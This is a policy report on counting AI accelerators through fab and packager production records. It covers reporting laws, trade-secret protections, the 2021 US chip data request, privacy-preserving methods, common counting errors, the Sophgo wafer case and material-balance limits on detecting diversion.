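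The 2026 tariff on certain advanced chips requires importers to report, so a domestic fab has nothing to declare unless its wafers leave the country and come back. A trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026 may create more demand for fab data. It lets Taiwanese companies that build fabs in the United States import chips free of the semiconductor tariffs, up to 2.5 times a plant's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times its capacity once it is complete. To apply those limits, officials would need capacity figures from each plant but would not need to know which products it makes.

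### The cluster reports of 2023

The United States came closest to a direct count of compute with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. It told Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to clusters in a single data centre, with fast internal networking, that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold was equivalent to

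10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 50,000 H100s

Unlike reports from American fabs, these reports would have covered chips made anywhere in the world, but they would have left out every cluster below the threshold, however many there were.

The legal method behind the reports is more useful here than the reports themselves. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, and in September 2024 BIS proposed making the reports quarterly by adding a section to its existing survey regulations. Commerce never finished that rule, and President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. Still, the proposal shows that BIS's lawyers thought the survey power could support regular reporting as well as occasional studies, though no court has ruled on whether it can.

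### Europe and Asia

Under the EU Chips Act, in force since September 2023, the European Commission and national governments watch for signs of shortage, relying largely on companies' cooperation. If the member states declare a crisis, the Commission can require companies to report their production capabilities, capacity and any disruptions. These emergency powers are meant for events such as a shortage of car chips, so a boom in AI chips would not trigger them. The planned successor, often called Chips Act 2.0, would help account for AI compute only if it required product-level reports outside a crisis. Europe currently has little reason to want such reports, since its fabs make hardly any AI accelerators.

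Japan's economy ministry already surveys factories every month about the quantity and value of what they make, ship and hold in stock, including chips by broad type. Factories have to answer because the survey is one of the country's core official statistics. The categories are much too broad to separate an AI accelerator from other logic chips, and the ministry collects the figures for statistical use. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 also lets ministers ask companies about the production and supply of critical goods, including semiconductors, but companies are only required to make an effort to respond. Japan has time to add a category for AI chips before TSMC's 3-nanometre production is due to start there in 2028.

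South Korea's supply-chain law, in force since June 2024, is also mainly meant to prevent shortages. It seems to let ministries request information about critical items, but not to create an ongoing count of production for each chip design.

A small change in reporting could achieve the most in Taiwan. Its Ministry of Economic Affairs already publishes monthly production statistics from a factory survey, which includes contract chipmaking as a category. The ministry could ask TSMC to break down its figures by product. This might require only a modest legal change, but the commercial and diplomatic objections would probably be much stronger than in any other country.

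### Bills in the American Congress

The best-known recent American bills on AI chips concern where chips go after production. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned a chip had gone somewhere other than its declared destination. These reports would help find smuggled chips, but they would not provide a count of the chips that stay in the United States.

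The GAIN AI Act would instead have made exporters certify that American buyers were not waiting for the same chips, so designers would have had to give the government some information about their orders. The Senate added it to the annual defence bill in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version. Neither bill would have required a fab to report its wafers.

The five-year extension of the Defense Production Act may matter more for fab reporting than any of the AI chip bills, even though it isn't specifically about counting compute.

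### The smallest change that would work

For US fabs, BIS may not need any change in the law, as long as Congress renews the Defense Production Act. BIS's survey regulations already let it demand information from companies. It could use a quarterly form to ask TSMC, Intel and Samsung for wafer totals by product identifier and the number of good dies. It could use a second form to ask Nvidia and other designers which finished chip each identifier belongs to and how many of each they sold.

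The White House's budget office has to approve government forms that go to ten or more companies. This form would go to only three fab owners, but under the government's rules, a survey of most of an industry is presumed to reach ten. BIS would be wise to get the approval in any case. According to its microelectronics form, companies face no penalty for ignoring a form without a valid approval number, and the approval printed on that form ran only to September 2024.

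The survey power is meant for assessing the industrial base for defence, and a company might argue that a permanent count of AI chips goes beyond this. The maximum fine of $10,000 is also less than the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a single 3-nanometre wafer, although the possibility of a year in prison should make executives take the requirement seriously. A formal rule added to the survey regulations, as BIS proposed for computing clusters in 2024, would make the duty clearer and harder for a later official to drop quietly, but only Congress can raise the fine.

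The other option is to amend the foundry rule so that the quarterly reports include approved designers. This would take only a few words, since the form, the deadlines and the contact at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already exist. BIS said in the rule that it may impose reporting requirements on approved designers if they raise national security or foreign policy concerns. It published the original as an interim final rule, which took effect immediately while the public could still comment. Export-control law does not expire in December, and its penalties are far heavier.

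An amended foundry rule would also cover chips made in Taiwan, because American export controls apply to many chips made abroad with American technology. BIS would then receive sales figures, by product, for most of the world's AI accelerators, but it would get wafer records only if it added fields for wafers and yields. Even then, the reports would leave out chips that a foundry made, packaged and sold within the United States. The best approach is probably to use the survey power for onshore fabs and the export rule for everything else. If BIS could do only one, amending the export rule would cover far more compute today.

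The Commerce Department could get fab reports through subsidy contracts without a new law or rule, but only from companies that agreed to provide them. TSMC's award for Arizona, which Commerce completed in November 2024, is worth up to $6.6 billion. Commerce can't change the terms on its own, and it loses bargaining power with every payment it makes. Reports from Intel would be harder to get, because in August 2025 the government turned the company's remaining subsidies into a stake of about 10 per cent. Intel described the investment in its announcement as passive, with no information rights. A company that builds a fab without a CHIPS Act award would have no contract to amend.

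The contracts would be more useful for a trial. TSMC could submit two or three quarters of product totals from its first Arizona fab, perhaps in return for easier terms elsewhere in the agreement. Commerce could then find out which fields the subsidiary can fill in, and which figures only its parent company in Taiwan holds, before writing a rule that requires them.

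## Commercial secrets in production data and how to protect them

Wafer counts by product and die test results make a compute account accurate, but they are among a chipmaker's most closely guarded figures. American law can protect them from competitors fairly well, as long as the government doesn't publish them. It gives companies much less protection against the government's own use of the data. Worry about that use helped limit what chipmakers handed over when the US government asked for supply-chain data in 2021.

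### What each figure reveals

| Field | What it reveals | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Die yield | Cost of each good chip; maturity of the process | Rival foundries; customers comparing foundries |
| Wafer starts by product | Size and timing of a coming launch | Rival chip designers; investors |
| Shipments by customer | Each customer's orders and market share | Rival designers; governments planning sanctions |
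| Division of scarce wafers | Which customers will run short | Investors; other customers |
| Lot dates and scrap reasons | Production time and recurring faults | Rival foundries |
| Site totals by process | How busy the fab is | Customers negotiating a price |

Die yield exposes cost. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and holds 62 dies, as in the earlier examples. The cost of each good die at yields of 50 and 85 per cent is then

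$20,000 ÷ (62 × 0.50) ≈ $645

$20,000 ÷ (62 × 0.85) ≈ $380

A designer that knew its rival's yield could work out how far the rival could cut prices. Several quarters of yield figures would also show how quickly a foundry was fixing the problems in a new process.

Wafer starts can reveal a product launch early because a wafer may take half a year to become a working accelerator. Anyone who saw the first large batch of starts under a new product identifier could guess when the chip would go on sale and how many the designer hoped to sell. Shipments by customer are sensitive because foundries work for competing companies. AMD, for example, could see from TSMC's order book how much Nvidia was buying.

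When wafers are scarce, how a foundry divides them limits what its customers can sell. If TSMC shifted a large number of 3-nanometre wafers from phone chips to accelerators, the news could move the share prices of several companies, and an official who saw it early could trade on it. The US Department of Agriculture has faced the same problem with crop forecasts. After an official leaked cotton figures to traders in 1905, it began preparing its most sensitive forecasts behind locked doors.

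### Why chipmakers object

Chipmakers say that disclosure would weaken their position with customers. A source quoted in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) warned that if everything Washington wanted leaked, it would be "really easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another". That would hurt the chipmaker with the worse figures but help the client, so it is not a strong argument that secrecy serves the public.

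The foundries' argument about trust is stronger. Foundries see their customers' designs and plans years before the public does, and rival designers use the same plant only because each expects the foundry to keep its information private. "Customer trust is one of the key elements to our company's success," a TSMC executive said in 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Refuses To Disclose Clients' Data to the U.S. Govt*. Foundries' contracts also require confidentiality, but they commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, so a foundry may find it easier to answer a compulsory request than a voluntary one.

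Memory makers sell one design to many buyers, so a leak about their inventory or prices could affect negotiations with all of them, according to one of Lee and Yang's sources. Information about a foundry's inventory of a custom chip is less useful to other buyers, because only one customer can buy that chip. Memory makers would therefore probably raise separate objections to a reporting rule that covered high-bandwidth memory.

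Chipmakers made a similar case in 2023, when the Commerce Department published its application form for CHIPS Act subsidies. Applicants had to project the new plant's wafer numbers, utilisation, production volumes, yields and prices, according to KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix asked to swallow tough pill over US CHIPS Act* (2023). One industry source told Lee and Blanchard (2023), in *S.Korea, Taiwan chipmakers express concern about US subsidy criteria*, that experts could read a company's strategy from its costs "at a glance". TSMC's chairman said some of the subsidy conditions were unacceptable. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all later accepted awards, so they and the department evidently agreed on acceptable terms. The applications contained projections, though, and a compute account would need actual results.

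### The 2021 request for supply-chain data

In September 2021 a chip shortage was holding up car production, and the Commerce Department suspected that some companies were hoarding. On 23 September officials met TSMC, Samsung, Intel and others, and the department asked companies throughout the supply chain to answer a questionnaire by 8 November.

The press usually described the request as 26 questions for chipmakers. In fact, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Request for Public Comments* (2021) contains 13 for chipmakers and their suppliers and 13 for companies that buy chips. It asked chipmakers for:

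- the process nodes they could supply, and their sales since 2019 by end use
- for the products with the largest backlogs, the past month's sales, the place of manufacture, the top three customers and each customer's share
- lead times, and stocks of finished and unfinished products, in days
- the ratio of new orders to shipments, how they divided scarce supply, and any spare capacity or plans to expand

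None of the questions on the list covered wafer starts or yields. Complete answers would have shown who was buying the scarcest chips, but they would not have been enough to account for AI compute.

A company could file two versions of its form, a confidential one for the department and a public one without the secrets. It had to justify the omissions and name the law it relied on. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government might use the Defense Production Act if companies did not respond.

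Taiwan's opposition Kuomintang accused the government of being willing to sacrifice TSMC's interests, according to the Taipei Times (2021). The party said the request contravened Article 2 of the Trade Secrets Act. That article only defines a trade secret, so the party presumably meant that the data would qualify as one. The Lincoln Daily News' *Taiwan, on chip information request, says respects US laws* reports that the economy ministry promised to help companies that faced "unreasonable demands". The ministry did not oppose the request, however, and by the deadline the minister was saying that it would be inappropriate for the ministry even to know what companies had submitted, according to the Taipei Times.

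South Korea's government objected more openly. Its trade minister told the US Trade Representative on 5 October that the request was too broad and covered important company secrets, according to KED Global's *S.Korea shows rare unease against US request for Samsung data* (2021). In China, people feared that Washington would use the answers to choose targets for sanctions, according to the South China Morning Post's *Semiconductor giant TSMC’s decision to cooperate with Washington’s chip data request*. An analyst in Seoul saw a related danger for Korean companies if they gave Washington the names of their Chinese customers.

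The department then reportedly compromised by letting companies group their figures under headings such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile" instead of listing customers, according to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021).

TSMC filed three documents on 5 November, two of them restricted. Its public form gave each chip type's share of its production and revenue for 2019 and 2020 but omitted customers, inventories and the main bottlenecks (Caixin, *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington*, 2021). Samsung marked its whole submission confidential and still left out its customers, citing its contracts. SK Hynix filed some data publicly and some privately, and reportedly gave its inventories by type of use rather than by product. The packaging company ASE left most of its public form blank and attached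 a restricted data sheet. Hyundai and Kia, which bought chips, reportedly decided not to answer (Kim, Kim and Jung, *Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data*).

The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* gives medians and no individual company's figures. For the chips that were hardest to get, buyers' median stock fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. The department could also name the types of chip in shortest supply, such as microcontrollers made on processes from 40 to 250 nanometres. It received more than 150 responses and described their quality as high, but it was still pursuing companies that had not replied or had given little detail.

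Voluntary reporting worked reasonably well for a question about the whole industry, because a median draws on many replies and a few evasive ones hardly change it. But a compute account needs exact figures from perhaps one to three fabs, and any of them could spoil a voluntary account by leaving out a single field. The threat of compulsion seems to have persuaded chipmakers to take part but not to name their customers. The Commerce Department may have learned more from the restricted files, which outsiders cannot see. A year later it sent the industry its mandatory survey.

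### What the law protects

American law protects companies' secrets well from public disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask for government records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Companies no longer have to show that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm. Their information qualifies if they keep it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A separate criminal law, the federal Trade Secrets Act, punishes officials who disclose business secrets without authority.

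The Defense Production Act, the most likely basis for reports from American fabs, also protects company data. If a company asks for confidential treatment, an official who deliberately discloses its answers can face a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, the same maximum penalty as for a company that refuses to answer. But the president can lift the protection by deciding that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defence. Export-control law has a similar exception for the national interest, and congressional committees can ask for the records.

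None of these laws stops the government from using the figures for its own purposes. A foundry could report that a Chinese company had ordered 5,000 wafers, and export officials could use that report to restrict the customer. Taiwan's economy minister said American officials had promised in 2021 not to leak the data, but that promise could not have removed the fear that they would use it this way.

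Census law gives companies the strongest protection, because it bars the Census Bureau from passing a company's answers to export officials. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that another agency could demand the copies of census forms that a company kept in its own files, and Congress closed that gap the following year. If the bureau collected the wafer data, companies would have little to fear from regulators, but export officials would get only the published total.

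Foreign law may restrict the most useful records. Since 2022, Taiwan's National Security Act has heavily penalised passing certain trade secrets to a foreign country without authority. The government's list of covered technologies includes chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below. South Korea requires companies to report or get approval for exports of "national core technology", which includes advanced chip processes. China's Data Security Law requires permission before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign law-enforcement body.

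A plain count of wafers finished in Arizona probably falls outside these laws. Detailed yield data and scrap reasons are closer to the technology the laws protect. If TSMC's American subsidiary had to obtain die test results from its parent, lawyers in Taiwan might well want their government's approval first.

### Why a total can give a company away

Publishing only a national total seems like an easy way to protect individual companies, but it does not work when few of them report. Suppose one company's fab makes 40,000 wafers, another's makes 10,000, and the government publishes the sum. The smaller company can subtract its own figure:

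50,000 − 10,000 = 40,000

If a total covers only two companies, each can subtract its own output to find the other's. Adding a third company protects their figures only if it is big enough. If the three make 40,000, 8,000 and 2,000 wafers, the second company can subtract its 8,000 from the total of 50,000 and conclude that the largest made at most 42,000, which is only 5 per cent above the true figure.

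Statistical offices have rules for deciding when to withhold a total. The simplest is a minimum number of companies, often three. A dominance rule withholds the total if the largest one or two companies account for more than a set share of it. The *p* per cent rule deals directly with subtraction. An office withholds the total if

total − largest − second largest < *p* per cent of the largest

If *p* is 10, the left side in the three-company example is 2,000 and the right side is 4,000, so the office would withhold the total. A total from two companies always fails because the left side is zero. The Census Bureau uses this rule for much of its business data and keeps its value of *p* secret because knowing it would make the estimates easier.

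Withholding a number is often not enough to keep it secret. If the government published a national total and the figures for every state except Arizona, anyone could calculate Arizona's. The government would have to withhold at least one other state's figure.

Under these rules, the United States could not currently publish its output of AI wafers. TSMC may be the only company making data-centre accelerators there in quantity, so the national total would be TSMC's own figure, and most of it might be Nvidia's orders. The government could publish a total for all new AI compute, including imports, because American fabs probably supply only about 4 per cent of it. It would have to avoid publishing an equally precise figure for imports, since subtracting that from the total would reveal domestic output.

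The chip industry already pools sensitive data when enough companies take part. The World Semiconductor Council (2026), which brings together industry associations from China, Taiwan, Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States, collects data on greenhouse-gas emissions and publishes only combined results. It is also collecting data on water use per area of wafer produced. Until about 2011, an industry programme called SICAS collected chipmakers' capacity and actual wafer starts and published the totals. These totals cover many more companies than an American count of AI wafers would.

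### Ranges, delays and totals of compute

A government could give a sensitive figure as a range instead of withholding it. If a fab reported "8,000 to 12,000 wafers" of the accelerator in the worked example, the result would be 352,000 to 528,000 H100-equivalents instead of about 440,000. The exact size of the order would stay secret, but the fab could raise output by up to half without leaving the range. Ranges work better for yield. A report of "60 to 70 per cent" would put the estimate off by at most about 8 per cent, although a competitor could still learn a good deal from it. There is a precedent in arms control, as the Chemical Weapons Convention uses ranges in some of its declarations.

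Reporting production data after a delay keeps the figures exact but makes the account out of date. Delay protects secrets because launch plans are much less sensitive once the chip is on sale, and yields are less sensitive once a process is mature. But the industry is growing so fast that a delay can leave out much of the total. If output grows 2.5 times a year, a three-month delay leaves out about 20 per cent of all the compute the fab has ever made, a six-month delay 37 per cent, and a year's delay 60 per cent. The first ten weeks or so of delay have little effect on an estimate of chips sold, because chips are sold some time after their wafers are finished. Companies and governments already use short delays routinely. Foundries, for example, have about a month after each quarter to file their export-control reports.

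Both methods do the least damage when they apply only to what the government publishes. Officials could receive exact figures every quarter and publish a rounded total a year later. A company that mainly fears its competitors might accept this.

Another option is to report compute instead of yield. The packager or designer would multiply the number of working accelerators by their speed and give the government only the total in H100-equivalents. If the company is honest, this loses no accuracy. But it hides the yield only if the government doesn't also know the wafer count. In the worked example, 10,000 wafers with perfect dies and a packaging yield of 95 per cent would make about 677,000 H100-equivalents, so

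440,000 ÷ 677,000 ≈ 65 per cent

which is the die yield. One total covering several products would prevent this calculation, because each product has its own unknown yield. It would also make mistakes harder to find, since officials could no longer compare the output of each design with its wafers. The American cluster reports planned in 2023 would have used total computing power in a similar way.

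### Letting an auditor see the records

An independent auditor could read the full records at the fab and packager and give the government only a total, with a statement that the records support it. The government would not see yields or customers, and the total need not be any less accurate. Accounting firms do something similar when they check a chipmaker's inventory for its annual accounts.

An auditor of wafer records would also need engineers who could tell a scrapped lot from a diverted one. Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to avoid disputes, so the government should probably choose and pay the wafer auditor. Companies would still have to trust the auditor's staff with everything, and if one firm audited them all, the same staff would see their competitors' secrets too.

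### Sealing the records until someone asks

A company can use cryptography to commit to a fixed version of its records without showing them to anyone. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) presents a method for a state that must make a complete declaration but is afraid to reveal it all at once. The paper applies the method to North Korea, which might fear that a full list of its nuclear sites would be used as a list of targets.

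The method relies on a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of digits. Changing one character of the document gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string or find another document that matches it. The state hands over the string, known as a commitment, and keeps the document. If the state later shows the document, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the document hasn't changed.

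Philippe and colleagues arrange the commitments in a tree, so that the state can open one without opening the others. Each site has its own hash at the bottom. Each hash on the next level combines two from the level below, and this repeats until a single hash at the top covers the whole declaration. To prove that one site was included, the state reveals that site's entry and the few hashes that connect it to the top.

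A fab could do the same for its lot records each year. TSMC's roughly 680,000 lots would fit in a tree with 20 levels. Proving that one lot was in the records would take 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and would reveal nothing about any other lot.

Each entry also needs a long random number. Without one, an official who knew the format could hash every wafer count from 0 to 100,000 and see which result matched. In Philippe and colleagues' design, the inspectors supply a second random number, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving that number.

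Inspectors can also use the tree to find omissions. For North Korea, the tree would have an entry for each of about 151,000 points on a map grid, nearly all marked empty. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the place and ask to see that entry. A fab's tree could have an entry for every lot number. An inspector who found a wafer at a packaging plant could then ask the fab to open the entry for the wafer's lot, and the fab could not add a missing record later.

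Until someone makes a challenge, the government learns only that the records exist. The fab would therefore have to report its totals separately, and the commitment would help inspectors check them. A commitment also cannot show that a record was true when the fab created it. Philippe and colleagues rely on site inspections for that.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) extends this idea by giving each warhead a chain of commitments that grows whenever the warhead moves or changes status, so its owner cannot rewrite its history. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, confirms that each change follows the treaty's rules. In principle, a fab could use similar proofs to show that its hidden lot records add up to the total it reported.

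No arms-control treaty seems to have used either system, though a research centre showed the US State Department a prototype of the warhead system in 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many of the ideal technical methods for checking AI agreements are not ready, but that physical access can often replace them. For a few fabs, letting an inspector read a sample of lot records would be simpler than using a cryptographic proof.

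### Calculating a total without seeing the inputs

Companies can also calculate a total together without showing anyone their own figures. The method is called secure multi-party computation. In a simple version, each company splits its figure into random parts and sends them to different servers. The two fabs with 40,000 and 10,000 wafers might do it like this:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
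| First fab | 71,300 | −31,300 | 40,000 |
| Second fab | −12,500 | 22,500 | 10,000 |
| Total | 58,800 | −8,800 | 50,000 |

Each server receives only random-looking numbers and adds them up. Combining the two sums gives the exact total. The fabs' figures stay secret unless the servers' operators share those numbers with each other, so the operators should be organisations with no reason to cooperate, perhaps a government agency and an industry association.

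Organisations have used this method for real business data. Boston employers submit payroll figures in masked pieces, and researchers use them to calculate the city's gender wage gap, according to Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023). The system was still in use for the 2025 figures. According to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*, the same technology now helps companies comply with a Massachusetts reporting law. This use is a close legal precedent for wafer reports. Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson (2011) used the method for companies' financial data and found from user feedback that companies felt assured enough to submit sensitive figures.

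An Estonian tax case is closer to the dispute over chips. Estonia's president vetoed a law that would have required companies to declare their invoices, partly because it breached business confidentiality. Researchers then built a prototype that could search for tax fraud without exposing the invoices. They estimated it would need ten days to process one month of the country's data. A compute account might involve only a few hundred numbers each quarter, so speed would hardly matter.

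Joint computation gives an exact total, but nobody can inspect the inputs for errors such as an extra zero. The servers can run automatic checks, such as rejecting a yield above 100 per cent, though these would miss a mistake that looks plausible. Joint computation also can't keep the figures secret when there are only two fabs, because each can subtract its own figure from the total of 50,000 to find the other's.

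The method would be more useful for combining the different data that the fab, the packager and the designer hold about the same chips. The three companies could calculate total compute without revealing the rest of their data to one another or the government. TSMC's test results for wafers made in Arizona might then stay in Taiwan, if Taiwanese law allowed the calculation. The result should cover several products, because if it gave the number of good dies for a single product, the Commerce Department could divide that by the number of dies on the wafers reported from Arizona and recover the yield that TSMC wanted to keep secret.

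## Errors, false entries and ways to check the records

A fab's report can be wrong because someone misread a field or because someone lied. Honest mistakes are probably far more common, and several of them can change an estimate by more than 10 per cent. They also make lies harder to catch, because officials can't recognise a diversion smaller than the ordinary error in the figures.

### Honest mistakes and how large they can be

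The simplest mistake is to enter wafer starts in the field for finished wafers. In a fab with steady output, the two differ only by the wafers scrapped on the way. But suppose AI output grows 2.5 times a year and a wafer spends 16 weeks in the line (half a year from first step to working accelerator, less the ten weeks after the wafer is finished). Starts then exceed finished wafers by a factor of

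2.5^(16/52) ≈ 1.33

With a line yield of 95 per cent, the overstatement is about 40 per cent. Officials can find this mistake using the fab's own figures, because for each product

wafers in the line at the start + wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + wafers in the line at the end

Wafers are whole objects, so the two sides should match exactly.

Yields that change while production ramps up cause a smaller but more persistent error. Suppose a new accelerator has die yields of 50, 56, 61 and 65 per cent in its first four quarters. An official who always used the previous quarter's yield would undercount the good dies by 11, 8 and 6 per cent in the second, third and fourth quarters. The counts stay too low for as long as the yield improves, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

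When another company tests the dies, the fab may have to file a provisional yield before the results arrive. If the true yield is 65 per cent and the fab enters a figure between 50 and 85 per cent, the count could be up to 23 per cent too low or 31 per cent too high. Even a correct test result may not show which product a die becomes. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how Nvidia blew electrical fuses on finished A100 chips to slow their connections to other chips. This turned them into A800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China. Their processing speed stayed the same, so a count in H100-equivalents would still have been right, but a list of chips by model would have been wrong.

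Dies can also wait a long time between the fab and the packaging line. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, describe a "die bank" of more than 2.9 million compute dies that TSMC made and Huawei obtained before deliveries stopped in late 2024. In September 2025 they expected the bank to last up to nine more months, so some of the dies had already been waiting for most of a year. An official who assumed the usual ten weeks from finished wafer to sale would have counted those accelerators much too early.

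A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can stop dies from becoming accelerators. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make enough dies in 2025 for almost 1.5 million of Huawei's Ascend accelerators, but they expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 because it could not get enough HBM. By those forecasts, counting SMIC's dies as finished accelerators would have overstated Huawei's output by roughly 80 per cent, even if every entry in the fab's log was true.

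Chips can be counted twice when a fab and a packager both report them. In the worked example, each could truthfully report about 191,000 accelerators' worth of production, and adding the reports would give 382,000. Counting at one stage and using the other only as a check avoids this. Inventories are harder to handle, because the same chip can appear as unfinished stock in one report and as a sale in the next. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves out AMD's unfinished chips, most of which AMD probably sold in the following quarter. It also deducts $2.45 billion, or about 28 per cent, from Nvidia's $8.8 billion of finished goods, because it counts the 700,000 H200s in that stock separately.

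Some corrections come months late. New American restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with H20s that it had made for China and could no longer sell. Epoch AI estimates their number at 600,000 to 700,000, nearly two quarters' sales, based on the resulting $1.9 billion write-down, and adds them back to the quarters in which Nvidia had them made. The correction is much smaller in compute because an H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's speed, by ChinaTalk's figures. The unsold chips were therefore equivalent to between 90,000 and 105,000 H100s.

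A fab's log would have included those wafers from the beginning, but fabs will also have to correct some figures late, for example when a packager rejects a lot that the fab had reported as good. A reporting rule should let companies correct old figures, as long as they keep the original entry and give a reason. An auditor could then check whether the corrections always favour the company.

### The wafers that Sophgo ordered

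The best-known case of a misleading entry in a foundry's records involves Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. According to the House Select Committee on China, Sophgo was a front company for Huawei and ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if they were for its own products. American rules had barred Huawei from buying such chips since 2020. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. It says it gave TSMC evidence that it had nothing to do with the matter, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

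The dies were discovered in October 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators and found a die made by TSMC. It matched the design that Sophgo had ordered, according to *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department added Sophgo to the restricted trade list that already included Huawei.

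Outsiders have never established the exact number of dies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, put it at nearly 3 million, close to Patel and colleagues' figure. Government officials told CSIS it was more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The two figures are compatible, but the gap between them is enough for about 450,000 of Huawei's two-die accelerators. TSMC must know how many wafers it shipped, so a report of those shipments by product identifier would have removed most of this uncertainty.

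Export rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, or $1 billion for $500 million of wafers. Claims Journal reported in April 2025 that the penalty could be $1 billion or more, though the Commerce Department had taken no public action against TSMC at that time. In August 2026, the House Select Committee on China still described the penalty as "potential".

Most of what TSMC recorded was probably true. Sophgo placed the orders, and TSMC printed the wafers with the masks for that design and shipped them. But the records were misleading about whose product it was. If officials had recognised the design as an AI chip, an account based on these records would have had the right number of dies but linked them to the wrong company. Heim thought the design itself should have been a warning, because it was for AI applications and TSMC should not have made it for any company based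 in China. If he is right, the layout files TSMC already had were better evidence than anything the customer told it.

The order was too small for a check on TSMC's totals to have helped. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, which is about 0.15 per cent of what TSMC's plants can process in two years.

TSMC warns that it can't be sure where its chips go, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China*. American regulators now expect more of fabs than they did when Sophgo placed its orders. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that under the November 2026 rule, fabs can no longer assume that a design performs as the customer specifies. The reported pause in shipments suggests that checking a design takes time, even for the company that manufactures it.

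Officials who use fab records to count compute should trust wafer counts, mask sets and die areas more than the customer's name or stated purpose. They could also buy accelerators on the open market and ask a laboratory to match the dies inside to the product identifiers that fabs have reported. A few chips of each type would be enough.

### Material balance and detectable loss

Nuclear inspectors have long had to decide whether a discrepancy in an account is an error or a theft. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that nonproliferation treaties require states to declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors then check those declarations by taking measurements at each site, verifying the plant's layout and keeping the plant under surveillance.

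The main calculation is the material balance. For each plant and period, inspectors work out the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant lost nothing and measured everything perfectly, the MUF would be zero. But plants that handle powders and liquids measure them with some error, and some material sticks to the equipment, so the MUF is rarely zero. Inspectors have to decide how large it must be before they treat it as suspicious.

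They can do this with the standard error of the MUF, σ, which measures how much it varies by chance. Suppose they raise an alarm whenever the MUF is above 1.645σ. If nothing is missing, they will raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. But if the plant has really lost 1.645σ of material, measurement error will push the MUF below the threshold in half of all cases, and they will miss the loss. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, the loss must be another 1.645σ higher:

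detectable loss = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

A plant that separated 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a standard error of 1 per cent would have a σ of 80 kilograms and a detectable loss of about 260 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Cameras and seals are essential at such a plant, because the balance alone could miss enough plutonium for dozens of bombs.

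The same calculation works for AI chips. Suppose a government infers from wafer counts and yields that its industry made 2 million accelerators in a year, with a standard error of 1 per cent:

σ = 2,000,000 × 0.01 = 20,000

detectable loss ≈ 3.3 × 20,000 = 66,000 accelerators

If each chip is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, a company could divert the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s before officials were likely to notice. That is three times the size at which American companies would have had to report a cluster under the 2023 executive order.

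A standard error of 1 per cent is also optimistic. The next table uses the yield ranges from the worked example and assumes a triangular distribution for each, with 65 per cent as the most likely yield.

| How the government gets its count | Standard error | Detectable loss from 2 million accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers by product, die yield of 50–85% | 11% | About 700,000 |
| Wafers by product, die yield of 63–67% | 1.3% | About 83,000 |
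| Wafers by product, total error of 1% | 1% | About 66,000 |
| Serial number of every package | Close to 0 | A few units, if the list is complete |

In the first row, more than a third of the year's production could disappear before the balance gave a reliable warning.

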